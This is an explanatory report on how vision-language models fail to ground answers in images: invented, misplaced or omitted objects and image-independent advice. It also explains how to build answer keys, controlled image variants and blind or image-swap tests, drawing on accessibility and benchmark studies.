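# Grounding failures in vision-language models: wrong object positions and answers not tied to the image

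## What counts as a grounding failure

A vision-language model (VLM) is a language model that takes images as well as text and answers in text. People photograph a room, a street crossing or a half-assembled shelf and ask the model what to do next. A grounding failure is an answer that does not fit the picture. It may mention an object that is not there, put a real one in the wrong place, leave out one that matters, or give advice that would be the same for any photo. Such answers can be as fluent as correct ones, so people who cannot check the scene for themselves are unlikely to notice the error.

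Blind and low-vision people are the clearest example of users who depend on grounding. *Are Large Vision-Language Models Ready to Guide Blind and Low-Vision Individuals?* (2025) concerns answers that guide them through a photographed scene. *Lost in Instructions* (2026) studies the help they get from AI tools when assembling products, and *Probing the Gaps in ChatGPT Live Video Chat for Real-World Assistance* (2025) studies the help they get with everyday tasks over live video. Robots also depend on grounding. In *AlloEgo-VLM*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2026) warn that a robot that misreads a spatial relation may make serious navigation errors or handle objects unsafely.

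Suppose a person stands in a kitchen doorway, photographs the room and asks how to reach the kettle. The kettle is on the counter along the far wall, about four steps away and right of the centre of the picture. A stool blocks the straight path to it, but the floor to the right of the stool is clear. The hob is on, and it is directly ahead of the person, to the left of the kettle.

### From photograph to advice

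Most current VLMs combine a vision encoder, a connector and a language model, a design that Pantazopoulos and Özyiğit (2025) describe as a common template in *Towards Understanding Visual Grounding in Vision-Language Models*. *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026) gives the sizes for Google's Gemma 3, which divides an image of 896 by 896 pixels into 4,096 square patches, each 14 pixels wide. The vision encoder, a network of about 417 million parameters, turns each patch into a vector, a list of numbers that represents what the patch contains. Averaging the vectors of neighbouring patches reduces the 4,096 vectors to 256, and the connector, a single linear projection, converts these to the format that the language model uses for words. Each of the 256 vectors covers a square 56 pixels wide, so a kettle on the far side of a kitchen may fill only one or two squares.

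The language model receives the image vectors and the question as one sequence. It takes in the image patches "exactly as if they were token embeddings" (Lee, O'Neill and colleagues, 2026, *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales*). A token is a word or a piece of one. Like any language model, it then computes a probability for each possible next token, given the image, the question and the text so far, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. Some models instead bring in the image through extra layers inside the language model, and others have no separate encoder and take in the patches almost raw (Chen, Ni and colleagues, 2026, *How Far Are We from Removing the Visual Encoder?*).

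No step in this process compares the finished sentence with the photograph. Any link between the two has to come from training, which rewards it only indirectly. The usual objective penalises the model for giving low probability to the answer in the training data. A high probability reduces the penalty by the same amount whether the model used the picture or guessed well.

Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, prove that training may reward a model only slightly for using the image. They compare the best possible model with the best possible model that ignores the image, and show that the difference in training loss equals I(A; V | Q), the information that the image V carries about the answer A once the question Q is known. The easier the answer is to predict from text, the smaller this difference tends to be. Suppose that in the training photos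 the kettle stands on a counter 95% of the time and on the hob 5% of the time. A model that learns those odds but never uses the picture has a loss about 0.29 bits per question higher than a model that reads every picture perfectly. If the two places were equally common, the difference would be a full bit.

How well models can predict the answer without the image varies widely. Across the ten domains Ahmed and colleagues tested, including chest X-rays, documents and video frames, supplying the image raised accuracy by between 1.2 and 77.3 percentage points. Lee and colleagues connected a vision encoder to GLM-5.2, a text-only model with 743 billion parameters. The combined system scored 56.8% on MMMU-Pro, a broad test of questions about images, and 42.3% with the images removed. Random guessing would score 12.2%.

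In encoder-free models, the training loss covers only text tokens, so image tokens receive a learning signal only when the text attends to them. In one such model, the share of attention on image tokens at a middle layer rose from 0.217 to 0.645 around the time the loss suddenly dropped. Chen and colleagues suggest that before the drop, the image tokens were uninformative and the model made little use of them.

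There is evidence that trained models use images. In *What Keeps Vision-Language Models Looking at the Image?*, Osaka, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026) cut off a model's access to the image partway through an answer, before it had stated the attribute in question, and accuracy fell. When they replaced the model's internal record of the image with one from a different picture, the answers shifted towards that picture. GLM-5.2 also gained 24.4 points from images on a test of spatial relations. The proof by Ahmed and colleagues concerns what the training loss can distinguish, not how often real models fail. It does explain why nobody can assume grounding from a low loss or a good benchmark score. Ahmed and colleagues also note that ordinary training data contain no blank or mismatched photographs, so models aren't taught what to write when a thumb covers the lens or an app sends the wrong file.

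### Grounding and the four failures

An answer is grounded when its claims about the scene are true of the scene shown and depend on it. Truth alone is not enough, because "the kettle is on the counter" is true in most kitchens and a model can write it without seeing a photo. Ahmed and colleagues define grounding purely as dependence. They compare a model's probabilities over answers when the same question is asked about two different images, and their measure is zero exactly when the change of image makes no difference. A model that swapped left and right in every photo would do well on this measure, even though its answers about left and right would be wrong.

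The table gives one correct answer to the kettle question and one example of each failure.

| Answer | Example | What is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | "The kettle is on the far counter at your one o'clock, about four steps away. A stool is in the way, so take two steps to your right, then four forward. The kettle will be just to your left. The hob beyond it is on, so don't reach past the kettle." | Nothing |
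| Invented object | "The kettle is on the far counter at your one o'clock, beside the toaster. Take two steps right to avoid the stool, then four forward. Find the toaster with your hand and the kettle is next to it. Careful, the hob is on." | The kitchen has no toaster |
| Misplaced object | "The kettle is on the far counter at your eleven o'clock, about four steps away. Pass the stool on its left and walk up to the counter. Careful, the hob is on." | The kettle is at one o'clock. The user arrives with the lit hob between them and the kettle |
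| Omitted object | "The kettle is on the far counter at your one o'clock, about four steps away. Walk towards it until you feel the counter, then reach forward." | The answer leaves out the stool and the hob |
| Image-independent answer | "Kettles are usually on the counter near the sink or cooker. Move slowly, keep one hand on the counter, and watch out for obstacles and hot surfaces." | The advice fits almost any kitchen |

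An invented object is one that the answer mentions but that is not in the scene. Researchers often call this fabrication or object hallucination. An omitted object is one that the task requires the answer to mention, such as an obstacle, but that the answer leaves out. *Two Causes, Not One* (2025) treats the two as separate problems with separate mechanisms, and reports that existing methods for reducing omissions often increase fabrications. A single count of both errors could therefore hide an increase in fabrications.

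The word "requires" limits which omissions count as failures. *Two Causes, Not One* counts any failure to identify or describe an object that is present, but a kitchen photo contains dozens of things. An answer about the kettle can leave out the curtains but must mention the stool. The omitted-object answer in the table gives the kettle's location correctly, yet a person who follows it walks into the stool. The prompt that *Are Large Vision-Language Models Ready to Guide Blind and Low-Vision Individuals?* gives to smaller models explicitly requires a section on obstacles, alongside the scene description and the actions.

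A misplaced object is in the scene, but the answer gives it the wrong direction, distance or relation to other things. *HalluScope* (2026) divides these errors further, separating errors about one object's position or distance ("the kettle is at eleven o'clock") from errors about how several objects are arranged ("the kettle is to the left of the hob"). It groups wrong categories with wrong claims of presence or absence. If an answer calls the kettle a coffee machine, *HalluScope* counts one object error, whereas this report counts an invented coffee machine and an omitted kettle. Comparing error rates between studies therefore requires checking how each one classifies and counts errors.

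Some false claims fall outside the four failures. An answer that puts the hob in the right place but describes it as off when it is on is ungrounded and dangerous, even though no object is invented, misplaced or omitted. *HalluScope* has separate classes for errors of colour, shape and number, and a test of guidance may well need one for whether things are on, open or hot.

An image-independent answer would be essentially the same with another photo or with none. The example in the table is vague, so a careful reader might suspect it, but other such answers are detailed. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) asked leading models of late 2025, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, questions about images without attaching any. On average, the models confidently described visual details more than 60% of the time. Asadi and colleagues call this a mirage and distinguish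 it from hallucination, where a model adds false details to an input it did receive. A mirage about the kitchen could include a kettle, a stool and a clock direction, and some of these details could be right by luck.

To detect image-independence, a tester has to compare at least two answers, one given with the original photo and another with a different photo or none. For the other failures, such as the toaster, the wrong direction or the missing stool, the tester can check a single answer against the kitchen photo. The failures can also occur together. If a model wrongly says the kettle is on the hob because kettles often stand there, it has misplaced the kettle and may not have used the image at all.

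### Grounding and pointing

Many papers use "grounding" more narrowly. Pantazopoulos and Özyiğit explain that in earlier work on images, visual grounding meant finding the region that matches a description. For example, given "the kettle on the counter", the model returns a box around the kettle. They prefer a broader definition that includes questions and instructions, but it still centres on localisation. Chandu, Bisk and Black (2021) found wider meanings in *Grounding 'Grounding' in NLP*. Language researchers use the word for any link between text and non-text data, while cognitive scientists use it for the process by which two speakers establish what they both need to know.

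There is only poor evidence that a model that can draw a box around the kettle will also give grounded advice about it. In *Where and Why is Grounded Reasoning Useful?*, Yan, Xue and colleagues (2026) examined models that write out the coordinates of relevant objects while they reason. Each time a model produced a coordinate, the researchers replaced it with a random one and let the model continue from the altered text. Changing the coordinates only after the reasoning was complete would have been a weaker test, because a sentence such as "therefore A is to the left of B" would still contain the position information.

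Across four open models, substituting random coordinates changed accuracy by less than one percentage point on every spatial and perception benchmark tested. On a counting benchmark, two of the models lost about three points. Outside counting, then, the models produced locations but reached their answers largely without using them. Pantazopoulos and Özyiğit also cite research in which training models to localise objects did not by itself reduce object hallucination. A box can help a tester see what a model has located, but users act on the written answer, so testers need to check that separately.

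### Frames of reference

Whether an answer misplaces the kettle can depend on the viewpoint used to interpret it. Suppose the hob is the top of a cooker whose oven door faces a user standing in the doorway. The user sees the kettle to the right of the cooker. But a cooker has a front, so it has its own left and right, as a car does, and the kettle is on its left. "The kettle is to the left of the cooker" is therefore false from the user's viewpoint but true from the cooker's.

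These viewpoints are called frames of reference. Lee, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Do Vision-Language Models Represent Space and How?*, take three main types from the linguist Stephen Levinson. A relative frame uses a viewer's left and right, an intrinsic frame uses the object's own sides, and an absolute frame uses fixed bearings such as north. In their main example, a ball is behind a car from the camera's viewpoint, to the left of the car for a woman in the scene, and on the car's own right side. English speakers who do not specify a frame usually mean the viewer's.

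The person with the kettle took the photo, so they normally want the viewer's frame. That frame can be wrong when the speaker stands somewhere else. *Visuospatial Perspective Taking in Multimodal Language Models* (2026) gives the example of someone who asks for "the jar on the left" from the opposite side, where their left is the listener's right. Chen and colleagues found that general VLMs tend to default to the observer's view. In their example, a sofa faces the camera and the model must find the plant to the right of the sofa. If that means the sofa's own right, a model that uses the camera's view picks the wrong plant.

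Clock directions avoid some of this. Twelve o'clock is straight ahead, three o'clock is directly to the right, and each hour covers 30 degrees, which is much finer than the half-circle that Lee and colleagues allow for "right". A kettle 20 degrees to the right of straight ahead is both "in front" and "to the right" under their rule, while its nearest clock direction is one o'clock. In *InSight*, Zheng, Wei and colleagues (2026) built a navigation app for visually impaired pedestrians that announces obstacles this way, for example a bicycle two metres away at eleven o'clock. Most respondents to their initial questionnaire preferred clock directions to left and right, though there were only five respondents.

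A clock direction still has to be relative to the user's body. If the user holds the phone at an angle, twelve o'clock in the photo is not straight ahead of them. *InSight* and the object-finding system in *Touvigation* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) both have the user wear the phone on the chest. Before building their system, Wang and colleagues interviewed eight blind and low-vision people about the AI tools they already used. Several described tools that switched unpredictably between frames of reference, placing an object first relative to the room, then to another object, then to the camera view. Even if each statement were correct in its own frame, the listener would have to work out the layout of the room before moving.

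The interviewees also complained that directions went out of date as they walked. Likewise, in the kitchen, "at your one o'clock" is no longer true after the two steps to the right in the correct answer, because the kettle is then almost straight ahead.

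## Preparing test scenes and an answer key

A tester needs to know where the kettle is to mark "the kettle is at your one o'clock" right or wrong. An answer key records which objects a test scene contains and where they are. A mistake in the key can lead the tester to mark a correct answer wrong or miss a real error, and researchers have found many such mistakes in widely used tests.

### Building the key

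The steps are to choose the scenes, list their objects, record positions, fix the user's viewpoint, write requests that can't be answered without the scene, and mark which objects a safe answer must mention. The result for the kitchen with the kettle might look like this, with distances in metres from the user's feet in the doorway.

| Object | Ahead | To the right | Clock direction | Must the answer mention it? |
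|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kettle | 2.8 | 1.2 | One | Yes, the user asked for it |
| Stool | 1.4 | 0.6 | One | Yes, it blocks the direct path |
| Hob, switched on | 2.8 | 0 | Twelve | Yes, it can burn the user |
| Curtains | 2.8 | −1.2 | Eleven | No |
| Toaster | Absent | | | No |

The choice of scenes limits what we can conclude from a score. If every test kitchen is tidy and well lit, a high score is not evidence that the model will do well in cluttered or dark ones.

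The object list has to be complete, at least for a fixed set of categories. If it omits a toaster that is in the scene, the tester will count a correct mention of the toaster as an invention. Neuhaus and Hein (2025), in *RePOPE*, relabelled the 500 photos behind POPE, a standard test that asks whether a named object is in the image. POPE takes its answers from MSCOCO, a photo collection with labels for 80 kinds of object. Among questions with the answer "yes", 9.3% of the labels were wrong and 13.8% were ambiguous, compared with 1.7% and 4.3% among questions with the answer "no". With the corrected labels, InternVL2.5-26B fell from first to tenth of 17 models on POPE's main score. For the benchmark in *DASH* (2025), two people checked that each object was absent from the photos meant to lack it.

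The clock direction can be calculated from the two distances. The kettle's angle from straight ahead is arctan(1.2 / 2.8), or about 23 degrees, which puts it at one o'clock (15 to 45 degrees). The kettle would have to be about 45 cm further left for its clock direction to change, so a tape measure is accurate enough.

Automatic calculations can go wrong by much more. In *ReSTI*, Sun, Rajaraman and colleagues (2026) audited STI-Bench, a test with 2,064 questions about positions, distances and movement in videos. For one set of indoor scenes, the test's developers had combined object positions from one coordinate system with camera positions from another, so the recorded object centres lay a median of 2.61 metres from the nearest real object. Across the whole test, Sun and colleagues corrected 547 answers, recalculated 583 under clearer definitions and dropped 282 questions. They now require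 every question to specify the object, the time, the coordinate system, the quantity and the unit. "How far is the kettle?" would fail because the distance could be measured from the camera or from the user's feet, and in a straight line or around the stool.

The viewpoint needs the same care. In *Understanding Space Is Rocket Science*, Hoehing, Rushe and colleagues (2025) label everything from the camera's view and keep people out of their photos, so left and right can't be read from the viewpoint of someone in the picture. For their AlloEgo-View dataset, Chen and colleagues recorded two readings of each relation, the observer's and the object's. Detection software could correct the observer's reading, but the object's reading depends on which way the object faces and needed extra correction by hand. Chairs often cause trouble, which the *Technical Report of RoboSpatial Challenge at CVPR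 2026* (2026) attributes to the way people take a chair's forward direction from someone sitting in it.

A request tests grounding only if the correct answer varies between scenes in ways that a model cannot guess. In STI-Bench, always choosing the middle number among the five options scored 46.9% on 1,129 numerical questions, where chance is 20%. *ReVSI* (2026) reports that always answering "two" scored 62% on the counting questions in VSI-Bench, a test about videos of indoor spaces. In the kitchen, the tester can put the kettle on a windowsill or the floor in some scenes. The model must also receive enough of the scene to answer. Many VSI-Bench questions became unanswerable because models saw only 16 to 64 frames of each video, none of which showed the object in question.

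The last column of the key lets a tester score omissions. In *GuideDog*, a dataset of street scenes for blind and low-vision guidance, Kim, Park and colleagues (2025) class an object closer than five metres as dangerous if it lies in the user's path and could cause a collision. Beyond five metres, they focus on moving objects that approach the user. This rule would include the stool but miss the hob, so a kitchen key needs a further rule for things that burn, cut or spill.

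### Real, staged and rendered scenes

| Source | Realism | Exactness of the key | Freedom to move objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing photos | High, with ordinary clutter and lighting | Limited, since someone must estimate positions afterwards | None, except by editing the image |
| Scanned rooms | High | Good where the scan is complete | Only in the 3D data, without a new photo |
| Staged photos | Fairly high, but often tidy | High if the tester measures the room | Good for kettles and chairs, poor for cookers |
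| Rendered scenes | Depends on the software and the effort | Exact | Complete |

*Perceptual Taxonomy* (2025) took the geometry for its 4,544 rendered images directly from the 3D software, but had to estimate object positions in its 1,258 real images by running several detection models.

Scanned rooms can provide both real photos and measured geometry. *SpaceCast-Bench* (Li, Su and colleagues, 2026) starts from 182 scanned indoor scenes and computes directions between object centres and the shortest distances between surfaces. But *ReVSI* found that scans missed objects clearly visible in the video and gave some objects impossible sizes. Its developers re-annotated 381 scenes by hand, rewrote the questions and rebalanced the answers. On the corrected test, Gemini 3 Flash's counting score rose from 45.6% to 65.7% and Qwen3-VL-32B's fell from 74.0% to 46.9%, which reversed their ranking.

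Rendered scenes avoid measurement error, but success on them may not carry over to photos. Hoehing and colleagues note that models have scored close to the maximum for years on CLEVR, a set of rendered geometric shapes, but still struggle with real images. In *Who Is Left of Whom?* (2026), five of ten models had perfect accuracy on simple synthetic scenes, so such scenes can no longer distinguish those five from each other. Images from AI generators are even cheaper, which is why *LRR-Bench* (2025) uses them, but they come without exact geometry and so need checking much as photos do.

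For guidance, staged photos are usually the best compromise. The tester can measure the room and move the stool, and the photos come from the kind of camera a user would hold. Rendering is most useful when a question needs changes that can't be made in a real room.

### Controlled variants

A controlled variant is a second version of a scene with one thing changed. In a kitchen scene, the tester might move the kettle to the other end of the counter, take the stool away or mirror the photo. If the tester instead used two different kitchens and the model gave the right direction for the kettle in only one, the tester could not tell whether lighting, clutter, distance or the kettle's colour caused the error. *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models* (2026) requires pairs that differ in exactly one factor for any causal analysis.

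When the tester moves an object, both objects in the relation should stay in view. Hoehing and colleagues contrast a beetroot in a bin with a beetroot outside the bin, so that spotting a beetroot is not enough to answer correctly. They warn that the camera angle may shift slightly between the two shots, which could give away the answer. A tripod reduces that risk.

When an object is too heavy to move, the tester can mirror the photo instead. This changes the sign of the kettle's sideways offset and turns one o'clock into eleven o'clock, but all distances stay the same. Hoehing and colleagues mirror photos only where this does not distort relevant text. The tester can also give credit only when the answers for both versions are right.

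Editing an object out of an image can leave traces. *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (2026) excludes edits in which the object remains identifiable, for example when the red glare of the taillights is still visible after the car has been removed. A stool's shadow left on the kitchen floor would cause the same problem. *SceneForge* (2026) removes the object from a 3D scene and renders the scene again, which updates the lighting and the background behind the object. For a real stool, the simplest method is to carry it out of the room and take another photo.

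Distance and height in the image are hard to separate in ordinary photos, because objects farther away across a floor also appear higher in the picture. A model could therefore judge distance from height alone. *Why Far Looks Up* (2026) separates the two with a rendered tunnel, where objects can sit anywhere around the walls. The researchers can then move an object from the bottom of the image to the top without changing its depth.

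### The chair study

Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Use of VLMs for Navigation Assistance for People with Blindness*, combined staged photos, controlled changes and repeated questions. They took 150 images of indoor and outdoor scenes with chairs, benches and sofas, keeping the camera in place while they changed the number and style of the chairs, the obstacles or details of the background. They then tested the models on a subset of the images, repeating each combination of scene and prompt 100 times, and reported 3,400 evaluations in total. That would fit 34 scenes with 100 queries each, but for the 13 navigation scenes they describe only 390 answers per model, from three requests repeated ten times. The design is still worth copying, although the models date from 2023 and 2024 and their scores are out of date.

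Claude 3.5 Sonnet always counted the chairs correctly in six of eight layouts and never did in the other two. In one layout of three chairs it always counted two, but in another it always counted three, so a tester who photographed only the second would have missed the problem. The researchers left the model's temperature, which controls randomness, at its default of 1, so its answers could have varied between repeats. The repeats therefore show a consistent error, whereas a single wrong answer could have been chance.

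When asked which of two matching chairs was closer, GPT-4V was right 97% of the time when the closer chair was on the left, but only 61% of the time when the photo was mirrored. In another scene, where the closer chair was on the right, accuracy rose from 13% to 81% after mirroring. Mirroring swaps the sides but doesn't change distance or lighting, so these results suggest a bias toward answering "left".

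When the researchers shrank the photos to 150 by 200 pixels, Claude's accuracy on the six-chair layout fell from 100% to 10%. Software may shrink a photo before it reaches the model, so a tester should check the answer key against the image at the size the model receives.

### How many scenes and how many repeats

Suppose a model answers correctly on 80 of 100 scenes, with one query each. The standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 100) = 0.04. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors, or about 8 percentage points, either way, so the true rate could plausibly be from 72% to 88%. Halving the margin to 4 points takes 400 scenes. This calculation assumes that the scenes are a random sample of the kind the tester cares about, but staged scenes rarely are.

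Asking about the same scenes again does much less. With n scenes and m queries of each, the variance of the average score is

B/n + W/(nm)

where B is the variance in the model's success rate between scenes, and W is the average variance between repeated answers to the same scene. Repeats shrink only the second term. In Claude's chair counts W was zero, because every layout produced the same result each time. The model averaged 75% over eight layouts. If a tester treated the 800 answers as independent, the margin would be 3 points. Eight layouts actually give an interval from about 41% to 93%, using Wilson's method for small samples.

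Repeating a question about the same scene shows how far a user can rely on a single reply. A model that is right 80% of the time in every kitchen has the same average as one that is always right in 80% of kitchens and always wrong in the rest. Asking again may reveal an error by the first model, but it will never reveal one by the second.

The same caution applies to several questions about one scene. *SpaceCast-Bench* has 3,862 questions, but they come from 182 scenes, and 48 of those scenes supply 81% of the questions. Error bars should reflect this, and one way to calculate them is to draw whole scenes at random with replacement, recompute the score, repeat this many times, and take the range that covers the middle 95% of results. Each draw should keep all variants of a scene together, including its mirror image.

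### GuideDog's street scenes

*GuideDog*, by Kim and colleagues, covers far more places than the chair study, with 22,084 images from 183 cities in 46 countries, taken from walking-tour videos on YouTube. The researchers condensed advice from organisations for blind people and from earlier research into three standards. Guidance should describe the surroundings, then report obstacles with their type, direction and distance, and finish with a short summary and a direction to take. It should give directions as clock positions and distances in steps.

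Software did most of the labelling. GPT-4o filtered out unsuitable frames and described the rest. A detector searched for 80 kinds of object that matter to blind and low-vision pedestrians, and a depth model estimated how far away each one was, counting 0.7 metres as one step. A VLM then selected the dangerous objects, and the pipeline turned the results into written guidance. Three sighted annotators reviewed part of the set and corrected errors. Of the samples they reviewed, they rejected 26.5% for image problems and 8.1% for failing the standards. This left 2,106 verified samples, while the other 19,978 have only machine-made guidance.

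The clock directions in this key are inexact because the software assigns them by horizontal position in the image, from ten o'clock at the left edge to two o'clock at the right. In a photo that spans 70 degrees, an object at the right edge is 35 degrees from straight ahead, or about one o'clock. A model that correctly answered one o'clock would not match the key's answer of two o'clock.

The scenes also differ from what blind users record. Kim and colleagues compared 50 clips from their source videos with 50 from EgoBlind, a collection of videos by blind people. The person filming stood still in 42% of the EgoBlind clips, and a cane was visible in 42%. Neither was true of any clip from the source videos. Their filter also removed frames in which the camera pointed at the ground or something blocked most of the view, though a blind user may well send such a photo.

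The main results are for models from 2024 and early 2025. LLaVA-OneVision scored 87.4% on multiple-choice questions about which object was present, and GPT-4o scored 74.7%. GPT-4o did better on questions about which of two objects was closer, scoring 67.1% against LLaVA-OneVision's 32.4%, where chance was 25%. Anyone using an answer key that recorded only which objects were present would have chosen the wrong model for guidance. Fourteen student volunteers also rated written guidance for 86 images on a scale from 1 to 5, and GPT-4o had the highest average, 3.90. Training Qwen2.5-VL on the machine-made guidance raised its rating from 2.48 to 3.59. GPT-4o had written the scene descriptions behind the reference guidance, so automatic scores that compare answers with that text may favour GPT-4o.

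### Doubtful labels and human baselines

Some questions have no clear answer. A kettle 15 degrees to the right lies halfway between twelve and one o'clock. Li, Su and colleagues drop directions close to a boundary, and distances within 10 cm of one. *ReVSI* leaves shoes out of its counting questions because people disagree about what counts as one object. It also doesn't ask the model to imagine standing at a bed, because a bed is too large to define a starting point. Neuhaus and Hein removed cases such as whether a teddy bear is a "bear". These exclusions make the key more reliable, but the score covers only the clear cases. For guidance, a tester can keep the borderline kettle and accept either hour.

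Measuring agreement between annotators helps find unclear questions. In *OmniSpatial* (2025), six annotators reached a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.84, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The annotators were initially the researchers, who may share assumptions missing from the instructions. High agreement also doesn't show that a key computed by software is correct. At least two people answered every *SpaceCast-Bench* question without seeing the key or each other's answers. They agreed on 98.9% of single-answer questions, but quality control led to 157 corrections to the key, about 4% of the questions.

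A human baseline shows whether the questions are answerable, and it depends heavily on the question format. In *SpatiaLab* (2026), people scored 87.57% on multiple-choice questions and 64.93% on open-ended ones. The best models scored 54.93% and 40.93%, respectively. Comparing the best open-ended model score with the multiple-choice human baseline would nearly double the apparent gap. A low human score may also mean that the answer key is wrong or the wording is unclear, so the tester should look at the failed questions before calling the task hard.

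Baseline participants should work from the same photo as the model, without having visited the room. Hoehing and colleagues tested four people, who averaged 98.5%. Each person saw only one question from each set of matched photos and captions, because people remember their earlier answers. Four people are enough to show that the questions are clear, but not to estimate how well people in general would do.

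### Images a model may have seen

A model may do well on a photo because the photo, or a description of it, was in its training data. MSCOCO has been public for over a decade, and the videos behind *GuideDog* are public too. For this reason, Hoehing and colleagues used only new photos they took themselves.

New questions about old scenes give only partial protection, and training data can also resemble a test without containing it. Cambrian-S-7B, a model fine-tuned for spatial questions, scored 73.2% on counting in VSI-Bench but 48.4% in *ReVSI*. *ReVSI* attributes such drops partly to training sets that copy VSI-Bench's procedure, including its faulty labels and predictable answers. Li, Su and colleagues keep their training and test rooms separate, but a model trained on their data still learns the question templates.

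New, unpublished photos of kitchens are the safest choice. They lose that advantage once they are released, and Hoehing and colleagues argue that a benchmark's difficulty is best judged when it is released. A tester who wants to compare next year's models with this year's should keep some scenes and their answer keys unpublished.

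## Testing whether the answer depends on the image

Checking an answer against the answer key shows whether it is correct, but not whether it came from the image. To test that, the tester keeps the request the same, changes the evidence and compares the answers. The usual changes are removing the image, swapping in another, masking, moving or mirroring the relevant object, and adding text that contradicts the image.

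Answers also vary when the photo and question stay the same, so the tester should first repeat the question with the same photo. If the clock direction changes in 30% of cases after the kettle moves, but in 25% when the model answers again about the same photo, the move explains very little of the variation. *GroundBench* (2026) ran its image-free control on 19 objects with one answer per prompt, and warns that such a run cannot separate dependence on the image from random variation.

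### Three measures

The image gain is accuracy with the image minus accuracy without it. The change rate is the share of answers that change when the scene changes. Pair accuracy is the share of pairs, such as a photo and its mirror image, for which the model answers correctly both times.

Suppose a tester has 100 photos of a kettle, half with it on the left and half with it on the right, adds a mirrored copy of each, and asks a model which side the kettle is on. The table shows the expected results for four imaginary models. The last two guess at random when they have no image.

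| Model | Single-image accuracy | Image gain | Change rate | Pair accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always says "left" | 50% | 0 points | 0% | 0% |
| Guesses at random | 50% | 0 points | 50% | 25% |
| Swaps left and right | 0% | −50 points | 100% | 0% |
| Reads every photo correctly | 100% | +50 points | 100% | 100% |

Each pair has one photo with the kettle on the left and one with it on the right, so the model that always says "left" scores 50% on single images and 0% on pairs. No single column is enough to tell the models apart. Pair accuracy, for example, is 0% both for this model, which ignores the image, and for the one that swaps left and right.

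Guidance can be worded in many correct ways, so the tester has to compare individual claims, such as the kettle's direction or whether there is a stool. Where a model's probabilities are available, total variation distance gives a finer measure. It is half the sum of the absolute differences between each possible answer's probability before and after the image change, so 0 means no difference and 1 means no overlap. In an example from *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026), the model was asked whether children were running near ducks, and erasing the ducks from the photo gave a distance of 0.996.

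### Removing the image

If no image is attached, a grounded model should say so and ask for one. If the test forces it to choose an option, its accuracy should fall to chance. Some models return nothing without an image, as *Ill-Posed by Design* (2026) found with Molmo-7B-D, so the tester has to give them a plain grey image instead.

The wording of a request affects how models respond when the image is missing. Asadi and colleagues got the invented descriptions by asking bare questions with no image attached. When they added instructions that are common in evaluations, most models described the missing images 90–100% of the time. But when they told GPT-5.1 that the image was missing and asked it to guess, its accuracy fell on all three benchmarks they tried. A tester should therefore remove the image without changing the wording of the request.

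If accuracy doesn't fall without the images, the model can answer those questions from text. It may still use a photo when it has one. For example, it might read the kettle's position from the photo and guess the same position without it. Accuracy can also stay the same because the model fails both with and without the images. In *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026), GPT-5.5 at its minimal reasoning setting solved 2 of 85 visual puzzles without the images and did no better with them. At its highest reasoning setting, it solved nine with the images.

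Researchers working on visual question answering, the task of answering questions about pictures, noticed early that a model's answers may not depend on the image. *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"* (Brown, Yang and colleagues, 2025) recounts that the original VQA benchmark reported scores for models that saw only the question. On Visual7W, a later benchmark, models given only the question and answer options were competitive with models that also had the image. Designers then began using these "blind" models to filter out questions. For MMStar, they excluded questions that language models answered without the image and chose the final set by hand. MMMU-Pro's designers started by filtering questions from an older benchmark, MMMU, in the same way.

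Without images, newer models can still answer many of the questions that passed these filters. GPT-5.1 answered 829 of MMMU-Pro's 1,730 questions correctly this way. Across four leading models of 2025 and six benchmarks, Asadi and colleagues found that accuracy without images was on average 70–80% of accuracy with them. This ratio doesn't measure the share of correct answers in which models ignored the image, and a model that guessed at random both times would have a ratio of 100%.

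Asadi and colleagues filtered MMMU-Pro again by removing every question that any of three models had answered correctly without images, which left 428. Some of the removed questions probably did require the image. If three models guessed independently among four options, at least one would be right on 58% of questions. Filtering can also leave too many questions whose text suggests a wrong answer. On MicroVQA, a microscopy test with up to five options, GPT-5.1's score fell from 61.5% to 15.4% after filtering, below chance. Asadi and colleagues accept that the filtered scores are useful only for comparing the models used in the filtering. *Failing to See or Failing to Know?* (2026) reduces lucky guesses by first dropping yes/no and either-or questions, then removes any question that a model answers correctly when a white canvas replaces the image.

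A blind baseline also doesn't measure what a model could learn from other questions of the same kind. Brown and colleagues trained a text-only model on four fifths of a benchmark's questions and answers, tested it on the remaining fifth, and rotated until it had answered every question. Its score rose from 24.7 to 42.7 on VSI-Bench, a test about videos of indoor spaces, but only from 24.2 to 29.5 on MMStar. Some of the patterns a model can learn this way are simple. In the depth questions of CV-Bench, a test of spatial relations and depth, books are the closer object in 60 of the 64 questions that mention them.

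Brown and colleagues fine-tuned LLaVA-Video-7B on questions in the style of VSI-Bench. Its score rose from 36.7 to 57.1 with the video and from 25.9 to 44.7 without it, so the benefit of seeing the video grew only from 10.8 to 12.4 points. Judged only by its scores with the video, the model would seem to have much better vision after fine-tuning.

### Swapping the image

In a swap test, the tester replaces the photo with one of another kitchen, where the kettle is at ten o'clock. A grounded answer should match the new photo, and if the new photo shows a street, the model should say that there is no kettle. An unchanged answer is evidence that the model isn't using the image only if the correct answers for the two photos differ. If both kettles are at one o'clock, the model should give the same direction both times.

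In *Decodable Is Not Grounded*, Liao, Shen and colleagues (2026) asked fourteen VLMs where one object was relative to another from the camera's viewpoint. For their main model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, they tried five replacements for the original image, including a plain grey image and a real photo from a different question. The table gives balanced accuracy, which counts both possible answers equally, so chance is 50%.

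| Relation | Original photo | Grey image | Wrong photo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left or right | 82.6% | 50.7% | 50.7% |
| Above or below | 69.8% | 70.3% | 68.6% |
| In front or behind | 31.6% | 46.3% | 45.7% |

The model needed the photo to tell left from right. For above and below, it did equally well without the photo. Liao and colleagues attribute this to a tendency to answer "above", but that can't fully explain the result, because always answering "above" would give a balanced accuracy of 50%. The object names must have helped too; a lamp, for example, is usually above a table. The photo may still have mattered somewhat, because scrambling its patches lowered the score to 60.5%.

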